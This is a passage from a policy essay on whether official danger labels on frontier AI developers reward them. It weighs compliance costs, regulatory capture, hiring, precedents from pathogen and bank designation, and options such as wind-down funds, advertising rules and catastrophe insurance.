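| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the compliance cost less than doubles. Compliance therefore behaves much like a fixed cost, but the amounts are tiny. The smallest model in the table would also fall below the final law's compute threshold for systemic risk.

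The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that they were affordable. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the heaviest proposal under negotiation, but the final law added duties such as reporting serious incidents. It also counted only work beyond what leading developers already did. A newcomer without a team for testing its models would have to pay for testing too, so the estimate probably understates the difference in cost between large and small developers.

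The estimate leaves out delay, which could cost far more than the paperwork. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a year, each week of waiting for an evaluation costs it about $38 million in revenue. This cost rises with sales, so it gives a large developer no advantage over a small one.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, under which complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI systems, or up to 17% of a system's total expense. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the EU had drafted duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a systemic-risk label.

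American estimates are rough too. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, examined a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the government. Officials expected compliance to take a company 333 hours in the first year. AEI asked three AI chatbots for comparison, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, even the highest estimate comes to $228,000.

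SB 53 requires more than a report, but $20 million a year seems far too high a cost for meeting its current obligations. For a developer just above the law's revenue threshold, $20 million would be 4% of revenue, while The Future Society's estimate for the largest models, about $1.5 million, would be 0.3%.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Critics called such proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. David Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic two years later.

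A licensing requirement could protect leading developers, since a start-up would need permission before it had any revenue. But when lawmakers proposed specific rules, large developers mostly tried to weaken them. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then cautiously favored it, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a less strict bill.

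Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with the vetoed bill, which would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier draft of the law, cites an estimate that a training run at California's compute threshold cost $70 million in mid-2024. For such a model, the vetoed bill would have allowed penalties of up to $7 million for a first violation and $21 million for later ones, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

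Developers also split over the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Microsoft, OpenAI and the much smaller French developer Mistral said they would follow the code, while Meta refused. EU officials had promised simpler compliance to developers who followed it, so a developer could do so without wanting the Act itself.

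This record suggests that most large developers expected the rules to hurt them more than any shelter from rivals would help. The record isn't conclusive, because a company may fight a heavy burden and still welcome a light one that hurts its competitors more. Anthropic's support for SB 53 best fits that pattern. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good reply, because a company that wanted protection from start-ups would have had a strong reason to oppose the exemption.

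Supporters of SB 53 also argue that it covers very few firms, all of them rich. When *SB 53 FAQs* appeared, the draft bill's revenue threshold was just $100 million, but only OpenAI and xAI were known to meet both that and the compute threshold. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models would reach the compute threshold by 2026, and that the number would grow rapidly after that. Critics worry that small developers will have to follow a different law in every state and eventually close. *SB 53 FAQs* responds that the draft put no new rules on small developers, and that bills in New York and Michigan contained much the same requirements for large ones.

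The argument that few firms are covered is convincing for California as long as the revenue threshold stays, but less convincing for Europe, which has none. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will be able to afford training runs above Europe's compute threshold, and the label will increasingly burden challengers unless the Commission raises that threshold.

Developers who publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them, have a separate objection. The European think tank interface explains that the EU exempts open-source models from its transparency requirements unless they pose a systemic risk, so the label removes an exemption that closed models never had. A developer also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or monitor how they use it. A rule requiring recall or monitoring would shut out open-weight developers however much they spent,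 and even small closed developers would gain. The SB 53 draft avoided this problem by not punishing developers for failing to report incidents they could not have known about, and by requiring shutdown plans only for models they still controlled.

### What cautious buyers choose

A label could also shelter a developer by making customers prefer it. In the GDPR study, concentration did not depend on whether websites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites chose to keep the big suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer a large supplier because its product is better, or because it complies better, which reduces their own legal risk. A cautious company choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer that has to test its models and publish its safety framework.

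There is very little evidence yet on whether companies do this. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* advises companies that buy AI tools to use the law's disclosures as a benchmark when assessing suppliers. But Secure Privacy sells compliance services, and its advice doesn't show what buyers do. Customers paused deals with Anthropic after the Pentagon's label, but this is weak evidence because the label concerned trust in the company, not what its models could do.

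Smaller developers often give cautious buyers little information to judge them by. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found that developers rarely mention the Act. Those who do mostly discuss who is responsible for compliance rather than how they comply. Some pass the responsibility to the people who use their models, and some state that the Act doesn't apply to them.

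Suppose a bank wants to spend $2 million on an AI model. Checking a labeled developer, whose test results and safety framework are public, costs the bank $50,000. Checking an unlabeled one with no such documents costs $250,000. The unlabeled developer must cut its price by $200,000, or 10%, to compete on equal terms. It could publish the same documents voluntarily, but it would then pay the fixed cost that its exemption was meant to spare it.

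## Whether danger attracts or repels talent

Engineers can get a rough idea of where the most powerful AI systems are from a danger label. The label may therefore attract people who want to work on such systems and put off those who think nobody should build them. People who want to make AI safer could join the labeled developer or stay away, since the developer with the most dangerous model also has the most urgent safety work.

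Even a small effect could matter, because few people can train frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported data from the firm Zeki on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies, and only some of them have that experience. Recruiting one of them from a competitor also weakens the competitor. Suppose two developers each have 200 such people, and ten move from one to the other because the other has been labeled dangerous. The labeled developer then has 210 and its competitor 190, a lead of about 11%, although the labeled developer's group grew by only 5%.

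A label could also change what a developer has to pay for talent. If those 200 people cost $5 million a year each, a label that made them willing to work for 10% less would save the developer $100 million a year, and one that made them demand 10% more would add the same amount to its costs.

### The list of dangerous pathogens

The best-measured precedent is the US government's list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and the Ebola virus that could severely threaten public health. Listing an agent puts duties on the laboratories that work with it, much as the EU's labeling of a model puts duties on its developer.

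According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), the select agent list took effect in 1997, and at first laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received a listed agent. Congress responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, with two laws. These required every laboratory holding a select agent to register and the government to vet everyone with access.

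Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used published papers to track who worked on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. The number of papers and researchers publishing each year rose after 2002, and new authors entered the field faster. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), the mass exodus of US scientists that some had predicted did not happen. Turnover did increase among anthrax and Ebola researchers, but not among those studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a comparison bacterium that is not on the select agent list.

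The field also became much less productive for the money it received:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola, relative to *Klebsiella*. The rules can't explain all of this. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories, which are expensive under any rules. Funding also grew so fast that much of it may have gone into buildings and training before it produced any papers.

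But some researchers did describe heavy burdens. They told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that paperwork doubled the time their work took and that research money went on guards and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that she had waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998, whereas new staff now waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they would train for it. A similar wait would do serious harm to an AI developer, because an entire model could be trained before a new recruit was allowed to start work.

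More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent research because of the rules. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people affected by US biosecurity policies. Interviewees said that researchers were frustrated by intrusive vetting and by the stigma attached to research that others could misuse, and this frustration may have contributed to some decisions to leave. Some institutions also stopped supporting the work because of its cost. The interviews were too few to show how common such decisions were. Most researchers apparently did not object to the label itself, since 93.4% of investigators in a survey cited by Morse said the government should regulate select agents.

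### The list, the money and the attacks

After 2001, a surge in government funding gave researchers another reason to enter the field. The biodefense budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a major US funder of this research, rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1,658 million in 2005. The table shows NIAID's research project grants, as reported in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

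| Fiscal year | Biodefense grants | Value of biodefense grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 36 | $8 million | 2,669 |
| 2001 | 95 | $27 million | 3,242 |
| 2003 | 491 | $205 million | 3,478 |
| 2005 (estimate) | 887 | $484 million | 3,280 |

The select-agent list existed in 1997, but the field stayed small for the next four years. It grew quickly only after the 2001 attacks and the new funding. This suggests that the label alone attracted few people, although the early list also imposed lighter duties and received much less publicity.

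NIAID's acceptance rates also suggest that researchers responded mainly to the available funding. In 2004 it funded 25.9% of biodefense applications and 23.5% of other applications. If the danger had deterred most researchers, NIAID would have had few applicants for a large budget and would probably have accepted a much larger share of them. If the danger itself had strongly attracted researchers, so many would have applied that their chances would have been worse than in other fields. The comparison is rough because the biodefense budget also funded work on diseases such as tuberculosis and salmonella, which are not select agents.

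In a 2005 open letter, more than 750 microbiologists complained that biodefense was drawing money and investigators away from other research. NIAID replied that the money was additional, and the number of its other grants did stay roughly level. It did not deny that experienced researchers were moving into biodefense, but said such moves were normal when a new field opens up.

Money may not be the whole explanation. Morse reports that Dias and colleagues still found an influx of new scientists into research with live select agents after controlling for funding, and found none for *Klebsiella*. The attacks or the stricter label may have convinced these scientists that the work was important. Many didn't stay, and Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

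The government gave biologists generous grants at about the time it tightened the rules. AI labels come with no such grants, so the biological evidence gives little reason to expect that labels alone would attract many people. A label could still help a developer recruit indirectly if it convinced investors that the developer was ahead and they gave it more money for salaries and chips.

### Moves between AI developers

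The best-known figures on AI researchers' moves come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Its report found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic kept 80% of the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023 for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

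Anthropic warns about AI more than its rivals do, and its general reputation for worrying about safety could have influenced the people in the retention figures. But they joined before Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, and their two years ended before it first applied level 3 to a model in May 2025, so that label could not have influenced them.

The lead over DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If Anthropic hired 200 people in that period, the margin of error on its retention rate would be about 5.5 percentage points, almost three times the difference. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and young for anyone to assess their retention properly. SignalFire itself said some of the movement was expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many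 long-serving staff.

Zeki's newer data show a larger gap. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

A fast-growing company has a high ratio even if its people leave at an ordinary rate. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. Anthropic therefore seems to have been better at keeping people, even allowing for its growth.

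Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of cash or shares that might soon be worth much more, morale was falling, and staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. That frustration suggests that researchers want to work at the frontier, and a danger label might help them find it. But people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic hardly need a label to know which of the three is ahead. All three companies also grade the dangers of their own models, so the existence of such labels can't explain why people prefer one to another.

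Secrecy may drive researchers away. DeepMind tightened its publication rules and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers think these restrictions made it less attractive to scientists. DeepMind imposed them to keep its methods from competitors, but a government could impose similar secrecy on a model it considered dangerous.

Dario Amodei refused to match the enormous salaries Meta was offering, so pay isn't the only thing that matters to people who join Anthropic. They might have been attracted by its concern for safety, its research or the prospect of valuable shares, but the figures on job moves don't distinguish between these motives.

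Surveys could measure motives directly, but the available ones rarely cover danger labels. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals at US companies about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing if the project was humanitarian. This suggests that many researchers care more about a project's purpose than about whether the institution behind it is dangerous.

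### The Pentagon dispute and the resignations

After Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse too, Fortune (2026) reported. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, more than 30 employees of the two rivals supported its lawsuit in a court brief, according to Fortune (2026). Defense officials suspected that Amodei had written his public refusal partly for engineers at rival companies and for employees upset about the use of Claude in Venezuela, Axios reported.

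Roy Bahat, who heads the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said in The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular* (2026) that the stance might help Anthropic keep its employees and win recruits. That is plausible, but there is no reliable public count of job applications before and after the dispute. Signing a letter is also a much smaller commitment than changing jobs. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed the court brief in March, but when he left Google in August he helped found a start-up instead of joining Anthropic.

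Some researchers have resigned from AI developers over safety or ethics. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was frightened by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning in a public letter that "the world is in peril". A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over its Pentagon contract.

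These are three of the many employees who leave AI companies every year for all sorts of reasons, though others may have left quietly because they were worried. The pace of development and the terms of a military contract would have troubled these three even without a danger label. Some worried researchers also move to another developer rather than leave the industry. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, accused it of neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

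By November 2026 the worry had spread well beyond a few individuals. Besides fears about releasing the newest models, Mills reported that some insiders wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to stop training new ones, and that several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. If people with these views left, the companies would lose some of the people who best understood the danger. But the same views can also be a reason to stay. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", which could persuade a worried engineer that the company is the right place to be.

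### Warnings and the founders of AI companies

One claim that danger attracts people concerns the founding of the leading AI developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that AI much more intelligent than humans could wipe out humanity. In February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

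Other evidence supports much of this. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky's work, then invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Tallinn and Altman took the danger seriously and concluded that they should help decide who built the technology.

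*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman could have been trolling Yudkowsky in his tweet. Yudkowsky had by then almost lost hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly, and said he had cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created. But a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect, so his regret doesn't refute Altman's claim.

A better objection is that the industry would have grown without the warnings. Neural networks were already making rapid progress by 2012, when Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, helped build a system that far outperformed its rivals at recognizing images. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, had commercial reasons to want better AI. The warnings therefore probably influenced who founded the leading companies, and perhaps how soon, more than whether such companies would exist. They also drew people into safety research,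 and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

Those early warnings were about a future technology, whereas a danger label today usually singles out an existing model or company. The label could draw recruits to that company, but it could also lead people to start a competitor they think would be more careful, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

### How to measure the effect on hiring

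No study isolates the effect of an official danger label on hiring. The select-agent research comes closest, but new funding and attacks came at about the same time as the stricter rules. A developer could run a much cleaner test with its own job advertisements after a government designates one of its models as dangerous.

The developer would randomly show each visitor to its careers page one of two advertisements that describe the same work and pay, only one of which mentions the designation. Suppose 50,000 people see each version, and 2.2% of those who read about the designation apply, compared with 2.0% of the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time, so the designation probably attracted applicants. The developer should also record how experienced the applicants were and how long those it hired stayed, because arrivals and departures both increased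 after the select-agent rules.

The test would understate the effect if many visitors had already heard about the designation. If 80% had, and reading about it raised the application rate among the rest by one percentage point, the overall difference would be 0.2 points.

The most sought-after researchers rarely answer advertisements, so studying them would require a different test. An outside group could ask them to choose between pairs of imaginary job offers that varied in pay, computing power, freedom to publish and whether the employer's model was officially designated as dangerous. If researchers were equally willing to accept $4.8 million a year from a designated developer and $5 million from an otherwise identical one, the designation would be worth $200,000 a year per recruit to the developer. Researchers might respond differently to real offers, but the test would separate the effect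 of the designation from the effects of pay and computing power.

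## How to designate without rewarding

Officials who label a developer or its model also decide when new duties start, whether to rule out a rescue, what the developer may say about the label, and how it can get the label removed. Financial regulators have tried most of these options on banks, insurers and the technology companies that serve them.

### Duties that start with the label

The FSB named the first G-SIBs in November 2011, but the capital surcharges began to apply only in 2016. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) leaves a much shorter gap. It covers technology companies, such as cloud providers, that financial firms depend on. Oversight must begin within a month after regulators notify a company that they have designated it as critical. If the company then refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, regulators can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide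 turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, the fine could reach €1 million a day.

Duties also need to grow with the danger, as the G-SIB surcharge does. Otherwise, the most dangerous developer will face no heavier duties than the least dangerous one. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), which proposes revising the US version of the surcharge, explains the current formula. A US bank calculates one score by the international method and another by a US method that also counts its reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. Under the US method, the surcharge is 1% for a score of 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point with each further 100 points.

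A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs $5 billion more capital if its US score rises from 329 to 330, but no further capital if the score then rises to 429. The Federal Reserve proposes narrower bands. If each covered 20 points and added 0.1 percentage points, a one-point rise would increase the bank's requirement by at most $1 billion.

A formula like this has to be updated regularly. The US method multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients based on data more than ten years old, so a bank's score can rise just because the economy has grown. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), a note from the banks' lobby group, blames economic growth for the rise in US surcharges. On 2 December, Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026) reported that six US banks face surcharges above the international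 level. The Federal Reserve wants to adjust the coefficients every year for growth and inflation, and was preparing to finalize its new rules that week, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). AI thresholds based on training compute go out of date much faster than these coefficients.

Firms will also fight over the details of the formula. The US method currently scores short-term wholesale funding as 350 × (funding / risk-weighted assets). A bank with $300 billion of such funding and $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 70. If it adds $500 billion of risk-weighted loans, its score falls to 52.5, although it relies on as much unstable funding as before. The Federal Reserve therefore wants to count only the amount of funding. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to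 the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. AI developers would presumably lobby just as hard over any formula for danger.

An AI regulator could scale the security standard, the number of outside tests or the wait before release with the level of danger it assigns to a system. Duties like these don't remove any of the rewards of designation, but they can outweigh all of those rewards if they are heavy enough.

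### A funded wind-down instead of a rescue

Investors may not believe a government's promise never to rescue a developer. The largest US banks' share prices hardly reacted when Congress restricted rescues. Removing the reasons for a rescue is more convincing. Under the FSB's standard, a G-SIB must have capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets must therefore have at least $180 billion that can absorb losses before taxpayers do. 第一财经 notes that a bank on the list must meet this requirement within a set period, in addition to the surcharge.

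An AI developer's wind-down plan would instead have to ensure that someone keeps paying the people who protect the model from theft, and keeps the model running while customers who depend on it switch to another. The plan would then have to provide for deleting the model or transferring it to an approved owner. DORA similarly protects banks that rely on a technology supplier for an important function, by requiring their contracts to guarantee a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The closest precedent for funding the plan may be nuclear power, where US reactor operators must set aside money in outside trusts to pay for dismantling their plants.

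Suppose the plan requires $500 million, held in a trust that creditors cannot touch. If the trust earns 4% a year and the developer's shareholders could have earned 10%, the trust costs them $30 million a year, a small amount for a large developer. If every large developer had to have such a trust, whether or not its systems were designated as dangerous, having one would not mark a developer as indispensable.

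The plan would weaken the case for protecting lenders, because the government could keep the model safe without paying them. It would not help much if the economy depended so heavily on one developer that no competitor could take over its customers. In that case the government might break its promise, and lenders would know that it might.

### Advertising the label

Britain has a rule against using a designation as an advertisement. In 2021 its financial stability committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament then gave the Treasury power to designate such companies as "critical third parties", and the regulators issued their final rules in November 2024 (Bank of England, *PS16/24*, 2024).

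The FCA's *CTPS 14.1 Referring to oversight by the regulators or Treasury designation* bars a designated company from suggesting that regulators approve of it or endorse it, or that customers gain any advantage by choosing it over a company without the designation. The company may still state that the Treasury has designated it and which of its services regulators oversee, if the statement is "fair, clear and not misleading". Similarly, US law bars a registered investment adviser from implying that the government has approved it or judged its abilities, but allows it to say truthfully that it is registered.

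DORA does almost the opposite. Regulators publish the list of critical providers every year, and each provider must tell its financial customers that it has been designated. A company that isn't on the list can ask to be added, and regulators must decide within six months. Under European Union (2025) rules, the applicant is expected to supply the information showing how critical it is.

A company might volunteer for designation, despite the inspections and daily fines, because banks may prefer a supplier that regulators supervise. Simmons & Simmons' *DORA* also suggests that the extra scrutiny could make a provider's internal processes more robust, which matters for its reputation. The number of voluntary applications would be good evidence of whether companies see the label as a reward.

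An advertising rule has few drawbacks, but it also does little to reduce the largest potential reward, which is news about the model's capability, because journalists would report an official finding even if the developer said nothing. A broader rule that stopped developers from warning about their own models would do harm, because the public would lose some of its best information about the danger. The rule should therefore cover only what developers say about the official label.

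### Privileges

In the US, designating a clearing house as systemically important brings it privileges as well as stricter supervision. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a security or derivative and pays if either defaults. The Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate clearing houses and payment systems, and FSOC designated eight in 2012. The act also lets them open accounts at the Federal Reserve, earn interest there and, in unusual and exigent circumstances, borrow from it.

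These privileges serve a purpose. A clearing house holds large sums of other firms' cash, which is safer at the central bank than at a commercial bank that might fail in the same crisis. But the privileges also let designated firms offer something that competitors without the label can't.

For AI, the equivalent privileges would be preference in government contracts, protection from lawsuits or priority access to scarce chips. Security is the hardest case. If a model is dangerous enough to label, the government may want its intelligence agencies to help protect it from foreign spies, and getting that help for free is worth a lot to a developer. The government could charge for the help or offer it to every developer with a model worth stealing. Refusing to help would prevent the reward but leave a dangerous model easier to steal.

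### What to label

Investors can learn from a capability-based label which developer is ahead. In the earlier example, a laboratory is worth $200 billion if it is at the frontier and $40 billion if it isn't, and investors put the chance that it is at 30%. Its value would rise to $182 billion if it got the label and fall to $47 billion if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average $88 billion, which is what the laboratory is worth before the decision, so the label adds nothing to its value on average. But a developer can raise its chance of getting the label by building a stronger model. A frontier laboratory has a 90% chance of getting it, so it can expect to be worth 0.90 × $182 billion + 0.10 × $47 billion, or $168 billion. One behind the frontier can expect to be worth $54 billion. The label therefore adds about $114 billion to the reward for reaching the frontier,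 at least until investors would have found out anyway.

Officials could label inadequate safeguards instead. US bank regulators do something similar when they sort banks by capital, from "well capitalized" down to "critically undercapitalized", with tighter restrictions at each step down. Banks don't advertise that they are undercapitalized. If officials found inadequate safeguards at 30% of frontier laboratories and 20% of others, the label would raise the value of the same laboratory from $88 billion to only about $103 billion, before investors subtract the cost of fixing the problem.

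A public finding that a developer's security is weak could also help thieves choose a target. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually give the company time to repair it before they publish, and a regulator could do the same.

Another option is to regulate a risky activity wherever it occurs. FSOC decided in 2019 to look first at activities across the financial system and designate individual firms only if that failed, then dropped this priority in 2023. An AI regulator could set rules for anyone who gives a model access to live computer networks. These rules don't single out any developer, so none can benefit from being labeled dangerous, but officials have to describe each dangerous activity in advance.

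Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for rules that apply to companies rather than to models or their uses. For example, a law could cover developers whose yearly spending on AI research reaches a certain level. They object to thresholds based on training compute mainly because a model's ability increasingly depends on other things. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better when it used more computation to answer a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill.

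Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the total includes failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether a small model built on that design is also covered. States could decide differently, so a model might be covered in one and not in another.

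A spending threshold reveals very little about capability, because investors can already see roughly what a large developer spends. It also lets regulators examine risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. But a list of the biggest spenders would resemble the G-SIB list, and lenders might conclude that the government considers those companies indispensable. A small laboratory with an unusually efficient method could also build something dangerous without reaching the threshold. Spending therefore seems a good basis for routine duties, such as reporting and security, but not for deciding which developers are dangerous.

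### Secrecy and grades

Investors cannot reward a developer for a finding they never hear about. US bank examiners rate every bank from 1 to 5 and forbid banks to publish their ratings. A regulator could keep AI test results confidential in the same way. The classified test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would at least begin in secret.

Secrecy makes it hard for the public to tell whether officials are doing their job. If a regulator finds a serious danger and does nothing, nobody outside can object, and the developer has an incentive to encourage the delay. A secret about a listed company is also valuable to anyone who can trade on it, and the company may have to reveal it when it sells new shares. Officials could reduce these problems by informing a committee of legislators immediately and the public later. The Federal Reserve waits about two years before publishing the names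 of banks that borrow from its discount window. After a similar delay, a finding about an AI model would be almost useless to investors trying to judge which developer is ahead.

The alternative is to publish graded results for every large developer, so that a label on one of them adds little new information. The Federal Reserve publishes stress test results showing how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to make the test more transparent. Grades can also push firms to improve. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, Jin and Leslie (2003) found higher inspection scores and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. Ho and colleagues (2019) attributed the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak, so the health benefit is doubtful.

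Grades do not stop investors from rewarding capability, because a high grade is good news for a developer whenever it comes out. But grades separate that news from the label, so officials can use the label for something else.

### The threat of designation and the way out

Schwarcz and Zaring, in *Regulation by Threat*, argue that FSOC's power to designate firms works best when the council rarely uses it. They think the power is useful because firms change their behavior to avoid designation. The threat also puts pressure on other regulators, who know that the Federal Reserve may take over supervision of a firm if they neglect its risks. Schwarcz and Zaring cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's reforms of money market funds as an example. Critics wanted the council to identify dangerous firms precisely and to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation, but Schwarcz and Zaring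 reply that nobody can identify such firms with that precision.

The council needs broad discretion for this to work. If it promised never to designate a firm that followed certain rules, firms could look for risks the rules did not mention. Schwarcz and Zaring also stress that "regulation by threat works only if designation is costly". Suppose a risky strategy would earn a firm $300 million and bring a 30% chance of a designation that costs $1.5 billion. The expected cost is $450 million, so the firm avoids the strategy. If designation also brings a rescue with an expected value of $600 million, the expected cost falls to $270 million and the strategy becomes profitable.

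The exits of GE Capital and AIG support their argument, because FSOC released both firms after they had reduced the risks it was worried about. Prudential's exit doesn't support it, because FSOC released the company after it had grown. A firm that expects friendlier officials in a few years can wait for them instead of reducing its risks.

The argument seems to fit AI well, since Schwarcz and Zaring recommend threats where risks are hard to identify and mistakes could be extremely damaging. But an official can misuse this discretion, and a federal judge found that Hegseth did so when he labeled Anthropic. FSOC's power has more safeguards. No single official can designate a firm, and Schwarcz and Zaring consider FSOC's varied membership and voting rules a better check than strict judicial review. An AI regulator with the power to threaten developers would need similar limits.

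A labeled firm also needs a way to lose the label, or it has no further reason to improve. GE Capital could do so by selling its loans, but a developer can't easily remove a model's ability to find software flaws, and would not want to. If the label depends on safeguards, the developer can lose it by fixing those safeguards. When officials remove a label, they should publish what changed, so that investors and rivals can tell an improvement from a political favor.

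### Insurance against catastrophe

An insurance requirement could make developers pay for the risk they create without labeling their systems dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from the fact that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a laboratory with $50 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the laboratory's own expected loss is only $250 million. A safeguard that costs $400 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $500 million a year and the laboratory only $125 million, so a laboratory that cares only about profit won't buy it. If the laboratory had to insure the full $200 billion at a price that matched the risk, the safeguard would cut its premium by at least $500 million a year, and the laboratory would buy it.

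Insurance can also make firms careless, because someone else pays for the accident. Trout thinks it reduces harm overall only if insurers do enough to prevent this, by inspecting clients, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. He favors requiring insurance only for catastrophes. Ideally, developers would buy it from a single specialized insurer that they own together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since all would share the losses. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the company.

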